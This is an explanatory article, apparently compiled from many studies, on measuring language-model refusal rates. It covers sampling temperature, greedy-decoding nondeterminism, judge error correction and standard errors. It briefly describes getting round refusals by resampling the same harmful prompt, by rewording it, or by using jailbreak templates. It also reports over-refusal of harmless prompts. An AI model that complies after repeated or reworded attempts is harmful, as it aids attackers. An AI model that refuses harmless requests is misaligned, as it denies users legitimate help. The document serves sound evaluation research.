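# Sampling variance and prompt selection in refusal-rate evaluations

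## What is a refusal rate, and what makes it vary?

A refusal rate is the share of a language model's responses that decline to do what the prompt asked. Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions on building a weapon, and to answer nearly everything else. Evaluators usually check both behaviors by measuring the refusal rate. They send the model a list of prompts, label each response as a refusal or not, and calculate the share that are refusals. The same model can produce a different rate on a second run of the same prompts because language models choose their words partly at random. The rate can also change if someone else labels the responses or chooses the prompts.

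### One evaluation from start to finish

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured refusal rates on 876 harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, after removing duplicates and near-duplicates. Four openly available models of 7 to 12 billion parameters answered every prompt 20 times, at four levels of randomness with five random seeds each, which produced 70,080 responses, or rollouts. Another language model, the judge, read each response with its request and labelled the response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Refusal rates averaged over all 20 runs ranged from 78.5% for Gemma 3 12B to 92.5% for Qwen 3 8B.

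A small choice, such as how to count partial answers, can change a refusal rate considerably. One of Larsen's judges labeled 83.1% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses as refusals, 10.9% as partial answers and 5.9% as compliance. The same responses give a refusal rate of 83% if partial answers count as compliance and 94% if they count as refusals. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) counts a partial refusal as half a refusal, which would give about 89%.

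Evaluations also need rules for other borderline cases. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests models on biological research prompts, counts non-responsive answers as refusals in its main run but leaves them out in a side analysis. There, most refusals from Anthropic's models came from a content filter in the company's API and never reached the judge. Whether to count those refusals depends on whether one is evaluating the model or the product. A model that doesn't refuse hasn't necessarily helped, so *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports harmful responses separately from refusals.

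All of Larsen's prompts ask for something harmful, so a refusal is the right answer and a high rate is good. Other test sets contain harmless prompts that look harmful. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a routine computing question. Researchers call refusing such prompts over-refusal, and here a low rate is good. XSTest, a widely used set, has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts. A single refusal rate for the whole set wouldn't show whether a model refuses the right prompts. A perfect model would refuse 200 of the 450, or 44%, and a model that refused 44% of prompts at random would have the same rate on average.

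### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score $z_j$ for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(j) = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_m e^{z_m/T}}$$

The decoder, the part of the software that picks the token, draws one at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text, and the model computes fresh scores for the next step. $T$ is the temperature, which the evaluator or the user sets. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy customer-service model with four possible next tokens:

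| Next token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| look up the order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| escalate the case | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| ask for clarification | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

The scores are the same in every column, so temperature alone raises the chance of drawing the denial from about one in a thousand to about one in thirteen. One draw can matter a great deal because every later token depends on it, so a response that happens to open with "I can't" will probably go on to refuse.

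As $T$ falls towards zero, all the probability moves to the token with the highest score. Setting $T$ to exactly zero would mean dividing by zero, so at "temperature 0" software simply takes the top token every time, which is called greedy decoding. Evaluators like it because it should give the same answer every time, so that one run per prompt is enough.

In practice it doesn't quite deliver that. Computers round when they add, so the order of addition can change the last digits of a sum, and that order can depend on how many requests the server is processing together. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that when two tokens are almost tied, a difference in the last digits is enough to change which one ranks first. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, observed this on one question. In one run the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75%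 and "have" 43.91%. In another it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, and the two answers differed from that point on.

Greedy decoding also changes the quantity being measured. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example with true/false questions that a model answers in a single token. Suppose the model's chance of answering correctly at temperature 1 is spread evenly across questions between one third and one. Its average score is then 67%. Under greedy decoding, it correctly answers every question where that chance exceeds one half, so its score rises to 75%. Refusal rates can shift in the same way. A prompt that the model refuses 60% of the time at temperature 1 may be refused every time under greedy decoding. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce variance. If users will run the model at temperature 1, a greedy refusal rate measures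 its behavior in a setting they won't use.

### Each prompt as a biased coin

Write $p_i$ for the refusal probability of prompt $i$: the chance that a given model, under fixed settings, refuses it on a fresh rollout. With $n$ prompts and $K$ rollouts of each, let $y_{ik}$ be 1 if rollout $k$ of prompt $i$ is a refusal and 0 if not. The refusal rate is

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} y_{ik}$$

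and it estimates the average of the $p_i$. Each rollout is then the toss of a biased coin that lands on "refuse" with probability $p_i$. The picture holds as long as the settings stay put and one rollout has no influence on the next.

Each prompt has its own probability of refusal, $p_i$, and these probabilities differ a lot. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model responded four times at temperature 1 to each of a set of harmless prompts written to look like attacks, and refused in 17.5% of rollouts. If every prompt had the same 17.5% chance of refusal, the model would refuse all four times on about 0.1% of prompts ($0.175^4$). It did so on about 9%. Some of the prompts must therefore have a $p_i$ close to 1, and many others a $p_i$ well below the average.

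In 100 tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads typically differs from 50 by about 5. This typical difference, 5 percentage points, is the standard error. For a single coin with probability $p$ of heads, it equals $\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$ after $m$ tosses, so halving it takes four times as many tosses. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors (more exactly 1.96) either side of the result, so 50 heads in 100 tosses gives an interval of about 40% to 60%. If the 100 tosses were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true probability of heads.

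Power is the chance of detecting an effect that is real. Suppose the coin actually lands heads 60% of the time, and the tosser will call it biased only if the result is too far from 50% to explain by luck under the same 95% standard. With 100 tosses, the tosser detects the bias only about half the time. With 200 tosses, the chance is about 80%, the level researchers conventionally aim for. The minimum detectable effect of a 200-toss study is therefore about 10 percentage points, and the study would most likely miss a 3-point bias.

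### What moves the number

A refusal rate has more ways to vary than a coin does:

- Random decoding draws new tokens on every rollout, so any prompt whose $p_i$ lies strictly between 0 and 1 can change its label on a rerun.
- Hardware and batching can alter even greedy responses, though they seldom change a refusal: Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, puts the rate near 0.16% for three small models.
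- Judges disagree, and when two of them labelled the same 35,005 responses for Larsen, one found 87.0% refusals and the other 80.4%.
- The choice of prompts decides which coins go into the average. In Larsen's data, requests for copyrighted text drew compliance 45.9% of the time, the most of any category, so a set without them would show a higher refusal rate.
- Wording matters within a single request: Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, found models accepting one phrasing of a harmless request and refusing a close paraphrase, although their similarity check was loose enough that some paraphrases may have drifted in meaning.

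The judge's instructions can also affect the measured rate. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, kept the responses and the judge model fixed and tried 12 versions of the judge's instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses that the judge called harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. This study measured harmful responses, not refusals, and harm may well be harder to judge. In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors*, for instance, the judge's refusal labels matched a human's on 248 of 250 responses, and both mismatches were about partial versus full refusal.

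More rollouts average out randomness in decoding, and more prompts average out randomness in prompt selection, but neither corrects a judge that is too strict. A confidence interval based only on rollouts and prompts therefore doesn't account for error from the judge. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, studied 141 prompt-and-response pairs from a safety benchmark. Differences between three judges made up 43.8% of the variance of the average score, while noise from repeating the same judging call made up less than 0.5%.

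### Three questions an evaluator may be asking

How much of this variation counts as error depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two deterministic models, A and B, that get 50 and 52 of 100 true/false questions right. B is certainly better on those 100 questions, because a rerun would give the same scores. But the 2-point gap is very weak evidence that B is better on questions of that kind in general, because another equally good set of 100 could easily have moved either score by 5 points.

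An evaluator may want only the refusal rate on these exact prompts, such as when they are requests that a developer has promised to block. Decoding is then the main source of chance error, and more rollouts can make that error as small as needed. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* computes error bars that fit this question by scoring all the XSTest prompts in each of 8 rollouts and reporting the spread between the 8 results.

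More often, the evaluator wants to know about a wider population, such as harmful requests in general, and uses the prompts as a sample of it. The choice of prompts then adds error that only more prompts, not more rollouts, can reduce. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, measured on the fixed set of prompts, from generalized accuracy across the wider population, and notes that two models can differ significantly on the first but not the second. Miller treats the questions as random draws from an unseen "super-population", but this is rarely true, because people who build benchmarks write or collect their prompts. The usual confidence interval accounts for chance in a random draw but not for bias in how the prompts were chosen.

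The evaluator may instead want to measure a difference between two models, or between one model with and without some change, such as a new system prompt. The error in that difference can be much smaller than the error in either rate. Wang compares this to an exam. If one student scores 50% this year and another scored 60% last year, last year's exam may have been easier, but the 10-point gap means more if both took the same exam. A paired comparison gives both models the same prompts and subtracts the results prompt by prompt, which removes much of the variation that comes from some prompts being more likely than others to draw a refusal from any model.

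How an evaluator should divide 1,000 responses among prompts depends on what they want to measure. To estimate the refusal rate on a fixed list of 100 prompts, they should run each prompt 10 times. To estimate the rate across a wider population of prompts, they should run 1,000 different prompts once each, if that many good prompts exist. To compare two models across that population, they should send 500 different prompts once to each model.

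## How often does a model change its answer to the same prompt?

Small open models give the same kind of answer to most harmful prompts every time, but for a sizeable minority of prompts the answer varies between runs. Larsen measured the size of that minority by running each prompt 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1). The five runs at each temperature used different seeds, the numbers that start the software's random number generator, so their random draws differed. Larsen last revised the study on 15 October 2026, and its figures differ from those in earlier versions.

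### Flip rates in four open models

Larsen scores each prompt with a stability index, the share of its 20 responses that carry its most common label:

$$\text{stability index} = \frac{\max(n_{\text{refuse}},\; n_{\text{partial}},\; n_{\text{comply}})}{20}$$

A prompt with 14 refusals, 4 partial answers and 2 compliant ones scores 0.70. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if it scores below 0.8, that is, if fewer than 16 of the 20 responses have the same label. The flip rate is coarser because it counts every prompt with more than one label, so a prompt with 19 refusals and one partial answer counts the same as an even split.

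| Model | Unstable, 20 runs | Flip rate, 20 runs | Flip rate, 5 runs at T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 6.7% | 18.4% | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.4% | 27.3% | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.0% | 26.3% | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 11.8% | 27.7% | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 24.9% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 16.8% | 19.4% |

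The 20-run figures combine runs at four temperatures, so a prompt can flip because the temperature changed. The five-run figures come from runs at a fixed temperature. Flip rates also grow with the number of runs. A prompt with a 95% refusal probability has a 23% chance of showing both labels in 5 runs and a 64% chance in 20. Flip rates from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same number of runs.

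Within a single temperature, the stability index averaged 0.977 under greedy decoding and 0.942 at temperature 1. A response therefore differed from its prompt's usual label about 2% of the time in the greedy runs and 6% at temperature 1, so the 19.4% flip rate doesn't mean that a rerun would change a fifth of the labels.

Requests for copyrighted text are by far the least stable. Larsen sorted the prompts into categories by keyword and found that 89.3% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with 22% of 118 hacking requests, 20% of 30 misinformation requests and none of 15 requests about self-harm. Larsen attributes this to the line between harmful and harmless, which is clear for self-harm but blurred for copyright. Copyright requests make up about 13% of the prompts, so the same models would probably look much steadier without them.

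Other features of a prompt predict stability less well. Prompts with words such as "bomb" or "hack" were slightly more stable, and prompts of several sentences were slightly less stable. Larsen also reports that within each model, stability falls as compliance rises, and interprets this as a sign that models answer borderline requests inconsistently. Part of that pattern follows from how the index is calculated. The index scores an even split between refusal and compliance as unstable, and on a set where models refuse nearly everything, prompts with above-average compliance are usually closer to an even split.

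The flip rate also depends on how partial answers are labeled. The average is 24.9% with three labels, 17.8% if partial answers count as compliance, and 11.4% if they count as refusals. More than half of the flipping prompts therefore switched only between partial answers and refusals. An evaluator who reports a plain refusal rate should expect a flip rate closer to the two lower figures.

### Why greedy decoding still varies

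Seeds have no effect on greedy decoding, yet 7.8% of prompts flipped across Larsen's five greedy runs. The responses themselves varied between runs. Llama 3.1 8B gave five byte-identical responses on 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so on only 17.6%.

The cause is rounding, which makes a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it gets 100.4, rounds to 100, adds 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which rounds to 101.

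A language model computes its scores using very long sums. The low-level routines that compute these sums, called kernels, split each one into pieces and then combine the results. Hydari and Iqbal explain that a kernel can return exactly the same result every time for inputs of the same shape, but may split its sums differently when the server changes the batch size, which is the number of requests it processes together. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their sub-networks, have another source of variation. *DiFR* (2025) notes that the sub-networks a token uses can depend on the other requests in the batch.

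Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab identified batching as the main cause in September 2025 and wrote batch-invariant kernels, which give the same result whatever the batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), these produced bit-identical outputs in 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B. They also cut throughput, the amount of text a server produces per second, by about 61.5%, though another team later reduced the loss to about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request that needs deterministic output forces its whole batch through the slower kernels, which cut throughput by 56% in the test.

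Evaluators who run an open model themselves can accept that tradeoff, but those who query a company's API cannot control its batching. The variation there may be modest. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that across thousands of completions from OpenAI's API with fixed seeds, divergences were sparse and clustered at a few token positions.

### How often batching changes a refusal

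Most changes in wording do not change the label. In Larsen's greedy runs, Llama's wording varied on 233 prompts, and its label varied on about 44 of those. Qwen 2.5's wording varied on 722 prompts, and its label varied on 72.

Kadadekar tested batching directly by sending prompts to models using greedy decoding under different batch conditions and comparing the labels prompt by prompt. In the initial study, of three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, an automatic scorer found a changed label on 0.51% of safety items and 0.14% of ordinary knowledge and reasoning items. A reviewer then read 63 of the flagged cases and judged that only 17 showed a real change in behavior. The other 46 were scoring errors, such as reworded refusals that the scorer failed to match. This check produced the corrected rate of 0.16%, which depends on one person's judgment.

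To test whether batching caused such flips, Kadadekar reran 55 flagged items, selected separately from the 63, on one server with two kinds of kernel. With standard kernels, 22 labels and 25 texts changed, while none changed with batch-invariant kernels. This is strong evidence that batching was the cause, but only for three small models on one type of chip and one version of the serving software.

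A larger comparison of 15 models found flip rates from zero to 2.39%. A model's flip rate correlated strongly (0.91) with the share of its outputs whose text changed at all, but the type of safety training didn't predict which models flipped most. There were 159 flips from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance, so they partly cancel out in an average. These rates come from automatic scoring without the manual check. If the scorer erred as often as it had in the 63 cases, the rates are several times too high.

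Kadadekar also kept the batch size at 8 and varied which other requests shared the batch. This test found no overall effect, but it could detect only shifts of about 4.7 percentage points or more, and Kadadekar confirmed that requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases. Of the 31 flips, 28 went towards compliance, an imbalance that deserves a larger test.

Kadadekar's 0.16% and Larsen's 7.8% are far apart, though both were measured under greedy decoding. Larsen's figure includes moves to and from partial answers, the unstable copyright requests, and mistakes by the judge, which nobody checked by hand. Each prompt also had five chances to differ. The rate is probably well below 7.8% for a plain refusal label on a typical prompt set.

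Results on small prompt sets can still change noticeably on a rerun. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between a model's refusal rates on 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones on matching themes. When a condition was repeated, the gap changed by 1 to 6 percentage points.

### Noise and bias in the judge

Some of Larsen's flips came from the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. It labelled the responses at its API's default temperature of 1, so its labels were partly random. Larsen checked this on prompts where all five greedy responses were byte-identical, so any difference in labels had to come from the judge. The judge gave mixed labels on 1 of 643 such prompts for Llama and 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5.

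At least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 greedy flips therefore came from judge noise alone. If the judge was equally inconsistent on the prompts where the response text varied, its noise would account for about 50 of the 81. Over all temperatures, the judge gave different verdicts on 0.44% of pairs of identical Llama responses and 3.61% of pairs of identical Qwen 2.5 responses, so a noise check on one model may not hold for another.

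Random noise in the judge's verdicts adds a second source of chance to each rollout's result. Running the judge with greedy decoding removes most of this noise, and averaging over more rollouts or repeated judgments reduces it.

Collecting more responses doesn't reduce systematic error. When Larsen's two judges labelled the same responses, Claude gave a different label to 2,520 of the 30,453 that Llama 3.1 70B had labelled refusals, while Llama gave a different label to only 203 of Claude's 28,136 refusals. The disagreement is mostly in one direction because Claude applied a stricter standard for a full refusal, so another million rollouts would leave the gap between their refusal rates about the same.

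A judge that mislabels refusals and answers at the same rate will still shift the measured refusal rate, unless the true rate is 50%. Suppose a judge mislabels a random 5% of refusals and 5% of answers. If the true refusal rate is 90%, the judge misses 4.5 percentage points of real refusals and adds 0.5 points of false ones, so it reports 86%.

An evaluator who knows how often the judge errs can correct for it. Let $q_1$ be the judge's sensitivity, the share of real refusals that it labels as refusals, and $q_0$ its specificity, the share of non-refusals that it labels as non-refusals. If the true refusal rate is $\theta$, the judge will on average report

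$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for $\theta$ to get the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a formula from 1978:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

If a judge has a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 90%, and the model truly refuses 20% of a set of harmless prompts, the measured refusal rate is 0.98 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 27.6%. Correcting for the judge's errors gives (0.276 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.176 / 0.88 = 20%.

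The same judge would report a refusal rate of 36.4% for a second model whose true rate is 30%. A real difference of 10 points then appears as 8.8, because the judge's errors multiply every difference by the denominator, 0.88. This holds only if the judge has the same error rates on both models. If those rates differ, the judge can report a difference where none exists.

$q_0$ and $q_1$ have to be estimated from a calibration set, a sample of responses that people have labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) puts the estimates into the formula and builds a confidence interval for the corrected rate. The human labels can easily be the largest source of error. If the 90% specificity in the example came from 50 hand-labelled answers, the uncertainty in that estimate alone would give the corrected 20% a margin of about 7.5 points either side, no matter how many rollouts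 the evaluator ran.

The correction magnifies errors more when the judge is weak. With a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 60%, the denominator is 0.3, so any error in the reported rate more than triples. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable in such cases. It also compares an alternative, PPI++, which starts from the refusal rate in the human labels and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the judge's rates on the full test and on the calibration set. An evaluator can in principle reuse Rogan–Gladen calibration for several models if the judge's error rates are the same for all of them, but Larsen's noise check gives reason to doubt that they are.

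The choice of calibration sample also matters. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) judged refusals by majority vote among three classifiers. To check the result, three of the authors labelled 50 responses, chosen to include 25 that the classifiers had judged to be refusals and 25 that they hadn't. The human majority agreed with the classifiers on all 25 non-refusals but only 20 of the 25 refusals.

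That sample suggests that 80% of the responses the panel labels as refusals are real refusals, with a 95% interval of roughly 61% to 91%. If that held generally, a panel refusal rate of 50% would correspond to a human-labeled rate of about 40%. Sensitivity and specificity computed from the sample would be distorted, because it was selected to contain equal numbers of each panel label.

### Temperature and the average refusal rate

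Temperature can move the average refusal rate as well as scatter individual labels, as Miller's true/false example suggested. Howard and colleagues compared greedy decoding with sampling at temperatures up to 2 on seven open models, using 1,300 prompts that a model should refuse and 1,350 that it should answer. They sampled ten responses to each prompt at each temperature. Weighting their three prompt sets by size gives these averages:

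| Model | Harmful prompts refused, greedy | T = 2 | Harmless prompts answered, greedy | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.4% | 75.7% | 93.5% | 94.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.3% | 85.0% | 89.3% | 90.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.6% | 80.0% | 90.9% | 83.2% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 83.5% | 82.3% | 83.1% | 83.5% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 86.7% | 80.8% | 86.4% | 88.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 79.2% | 78.3% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
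| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.5% | 76.0% | 93.4% | 91.8% |

All seven models had lower refusal rates on harmful prompts at temperature 2 than under greedy decoding, by 1 to 9 percentage points. Some drop was expected, because most refusals on a harmful set are already likely, and greedy decoding makes them certain. Higher temperatures also produce unusual openings. Of Qwen2.5-7B's 91 greedy refusals on harmful prompts from one set, 87 began "I'm sorry, but I". At temperature 2, 43% of samples on the refused prompts departed from the greedy opening within four tokens.

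Qwen3.8-27B changed most, but part of its drop comes from garbled text, which counts as neither a refusal nor an answer. At most 7.2% of responses in any group were garbled. The model's answer rate on XSTest's harmless prompts fell by 11.6 points, so at least 4 of those points must be extra refusals. Higher temperature therefore made this model less likely to refuse harmful requests and more likely to refuse some harmless ones.

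The headline figure in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* is that models kept an average of 91.9% of their greedy refusals at temperature 2. This figure covers only prompts that the model refused under greedy decoding, so it can't rise above 100%, and it omits prompts that changed from an answer to a refusal. Gemma-4-E2B kept between 93% and 96% of its greedy refusals, depending on the prompt set, but its refusal rate on harmful prompts fell by only about 1 percentage point.

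Most evaluations also use temperatures far below 2. At temperature 1, the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B correctly chose between refusing and answering was within 0.2 points of its rate under greedy decoding on each of the three prompt sets. In Larsen's data, full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, which may indicate a shift in the opposite direction. Larsen suspects that the responses had become less coherent rather than safer.

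Raising the temperature can also cause a judge that looks for stock phrases to miss refusals. Among harmful prompts that Qwen2.5-7B refused under greedy decoding, the share of responses with a standard refusal opening fell from 72.5% at temperature 1 to 47.3% at temperature 2. The panel, which read the whole response, found that refusals fell only from 95.6% to 92.5%, so the model had mostly changed its wording.

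Evaluators should report the other sampling settings along with the temperature, because temperature alone doesn't determine how often a model changes its answer. Larsen let the decoder draw from the entire vocabulary and saw 23.6% of prompts flip for Llama 3.1 8B in five runs at temperature 1. Howard and colleagues used the same model and temperature but discarded unlikely tokens before each draw. Only 3.2% of the prompts that the model refused under greedy decoding produced a non-refusal in ten runs. The two studies also used different prompts and labels, so discarding tokens explains only part of the gap.

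### Larger and newer models

Published data from repeated runs of the largest models are scarce, and there seem to be none for the leading closed models of late 2026. The best recent evidence covers open models of up to 27 billion parameters. Howard and colleagues took prompts that each model refused under greedy decoding, sampled ten responses to each, and reported the share of prompts with at least one coherent non-refusal. At temperature 1, this share was 14.2% for Qwen3.8-27B, 6.8% for Gemma-4-12B and 16.9% for the smaller Gemma-4-E4B. At temperature 2, it rose to 28.4%, 14.5% and 38.2%, respectively. Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since the share was higher for Qwen3.8-27B than for Gemma-4-12B at both temperatures.

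These figures matter most when an attacker needs only one success. Larsen found at least one fully compliant response for 454 of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model. Among those 454, the median expected number of attempts needed to get one was 2.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tested three open models and one large closed model, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The study ran about 90 risky prompts on each model, 100 times per prompt at temperature 0 and fewer times at 0.5 and 0.8. For every model, fewer prompts were free of failures after 100 runs than after 3, as one would expect when failures are rare but possible.

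The average failure rate barely changed with temperature for GPT-4o and two of the three open models. For the third, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, it fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to 3% at 0.8. This drop is weak evidence about refusal because Broadwater counts gibberish as a failure, and gibberish made up 6.1 of the roughly 8 percentage points at temperature 0.

*Prompt Injection Evaluations* (Heverin, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with 25 reworded versions of each prompt. Each model complied at least once on about three in ten of the prompts it had initially refused. The study never repeated the original prompts, so these figures combine the effect of rewording with the randomness of decoding. Also running each unchanged prompt 25 times would have separated the two.

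## How precise is a refusal rate, and how small a difference can it detect?

When an evaluator measures a single model's refusal rate, the choice of prompts usually adds more uncertainty than labels that change between runs. A model refuses most prompts in a typical harmful set nearly every time, so rerunning them adds little information. When an evaluator compares two similar models on the same prompts, most of the variation between prompts cancels out, and random decoding becomes the main obstacle to detecting a small difference.

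### Between-prompt and within-prompt variance

Miller splits the error in an average score into two parts using the law of total variance, and the same steps work for refusals. Take one prompt with refusal probability $p_i$. Each rollout is a coin toss with mean $p_i$ and variance $p_i(1-p_i)$, so the share of refusals in $K$ rollouts, $\bar{y}_i$, has mean $p_i$ and variance $p_i(1-p_i)/K$. By the law of total variance, the variance of $\bar{y}_i$ across randomly drawn prompts is the variance of those means plus the average of those variances:

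$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{y}_i) = \operatorname{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\operatorname{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{K} = V + \frac{W}{K}$$

$V$ is the between-prompt variance and $W$ the within-prompt variance. The refusal rate averages $n$ of these shares, so if the prompts are independent draws,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{R}) = \frac{V + W/K}{n}$$

and the standard error is the square root. Adding prompts shrinks both parts, while adding rollouts shrinks only the second.

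With yes-or-no labels, $V + W$ always equals $R(1-R)$, where $R$ is the true average refusal rate. One rollout per prompt therefore gives a standard error of $\sqrt{R(1-R)/n}$, the same as for $n$ flips of a single coin, and the data can't show how the variance divides between $V$ and $W$. That split can differ a lot between tests with the same average. In NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a group of models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks. On word problems about small tables, results varied a lot between questions but were fairly consistent for each question. On questions about whether an argument is valid, results varied less between questions and more between attempts at the same question.

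Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful prompts on average, with $V = 0.072$ and $W = 0.018$. It would have these values if it always refused 86.4% of prompts, always answered 6.4%, and refused the other 7.2% half the time. These numbers are invented, but a large constant majority with a variable minority is the pattern Larsen found. With 400 prompts, the standard errors in percentage points are:

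| Quantity of interest | K = 1 | K = 10 | Unlimited rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate across the wider population | 1.50 | 1.36 | 1.34 |
| Refusal rate on these 400 prompts | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0 |

For the wider population, 3,600 extra responses reduce the error by only 0.14 points. Adding 88 new prompts and running every prompt once would give the same improvement. Extra rollouts help more in Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, so $V = 1/12$ and $W = 1/6$. A second answer to each question cuts the variance by a third, four answers cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. In the refusal case the limit is one fifth, because $W$ is only a fifth of the total.

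For the fixed list of prompts, $V$ drops out and the standard error is $\sqrt{W/(nK)}$. An evaluator who reports an error of 0.21 for a claim about harmful requests in general understates the error by a factor of more than six. Messing finds that several capability benchmarks publish error bars based only on reruns. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents, the published bars separate 4 of 16 neighboring pairs of models, but none remain separated when the bars also account for the choice of tasks and of the software around the model.

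### Calculating the standard error from rollouts

To get the population standard error, the evaluator divides the standard deviation of the $n$ per-prompt refusal shares by $\sqrt{n}$. This doesn't require knowing $V$ and $W$, because the variation among those shares already reflects both parts of the variance.

For the fixed-list error, or to plan a later study, the evaluator does need $W$, which can come from the same data:

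$$\hat{W} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{K}{K-1}\,\bar{y}_i(1-\bar{y}_i), \qquad \hat{V} = \operatorname{Var}(\bar{y}_i) - \frac{\hat{W}}{K}$$

A prompt with 8 refusals in 10 rollouts contributes 0.16 × 10/9, or about 0.178, to the average for $W$. The subtraction in the second formula removes decoding noise that would otherwise be counted as real differences between prompts, and it matters most when $K$ is small. Wang tested the equivalent correction for two models on a math benchmark with five answers per question. Without it, estimates of the between-question variance had a typical error of about 70%, even with 2,000 questions.

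Some evaluators instead rerun the whole test and measure the spread of the final scores. For a fixed list of questions, this estimate is correct on average but very imprecise, since five runs provide only five scores. In Wang's simulation of 100 questions and five runs, the variance estimated this way was about 500 times as variable as one computed question by question from the same data.

Treating all 4,000 responses in the example as independent observations gives the wrong standard error for either purpose. The result, $\sqrt{0.09/4000}$ or 0.47 points, is more than twice the correct value for the fixed list and about a third of the correct value for the population. A 95% interval built from it would contain the true population rate only about half the time.

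Ten rollouts of one prompt share the same $p_i$, so the responses aren't independent. Their correlation is $V/(V+W)$, which is 0.8 here. With $K$ rollouts per prompt, the true variance is $1 + (K-1) \times 0.8$ times the pooled variance, a multiplier called the design effect. For $K = 10$ it is 8.2, so the 4,000 responses provide about as much information about the population as 488 independent ones.

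### Paraphrases and templates

Different prompts can also be too alike to count separately. Many refusal sets contain several paraphrases of each request, or place each request inside a series of jailbreak templates, which are ready-made wrappers meant to get around a model's safety training. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which adds the products of deviations for every pair of prompts in the same group:

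$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i \in c}\sum_{\substack{j \in c \\ j \neq i}}(\bar{y}_i - \hat{R})(\bar{y}_j - \hat{R})}$$

The error grows if prompts in a group tend to be above or below the average together, because the products are then mostly positive, but it stays the same if the prompts behave independently and the products cancel. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered error about three times the ordinary one (1.34 against 0.44). The ratio was only 1.1 for another reading test.

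Suppose the 400 prompts in a refusal set are 40 requests in 10 templates each, and results for the same request have a 0.5 correlation. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The standard error with one rollout rises from 1.5 to 3.5 points, and the set is about as precise as 73 independent prompts. This standard error applies only to new requests in the same ten templates, and a claim about jailbreak templates in general would rest on a sample of ten.

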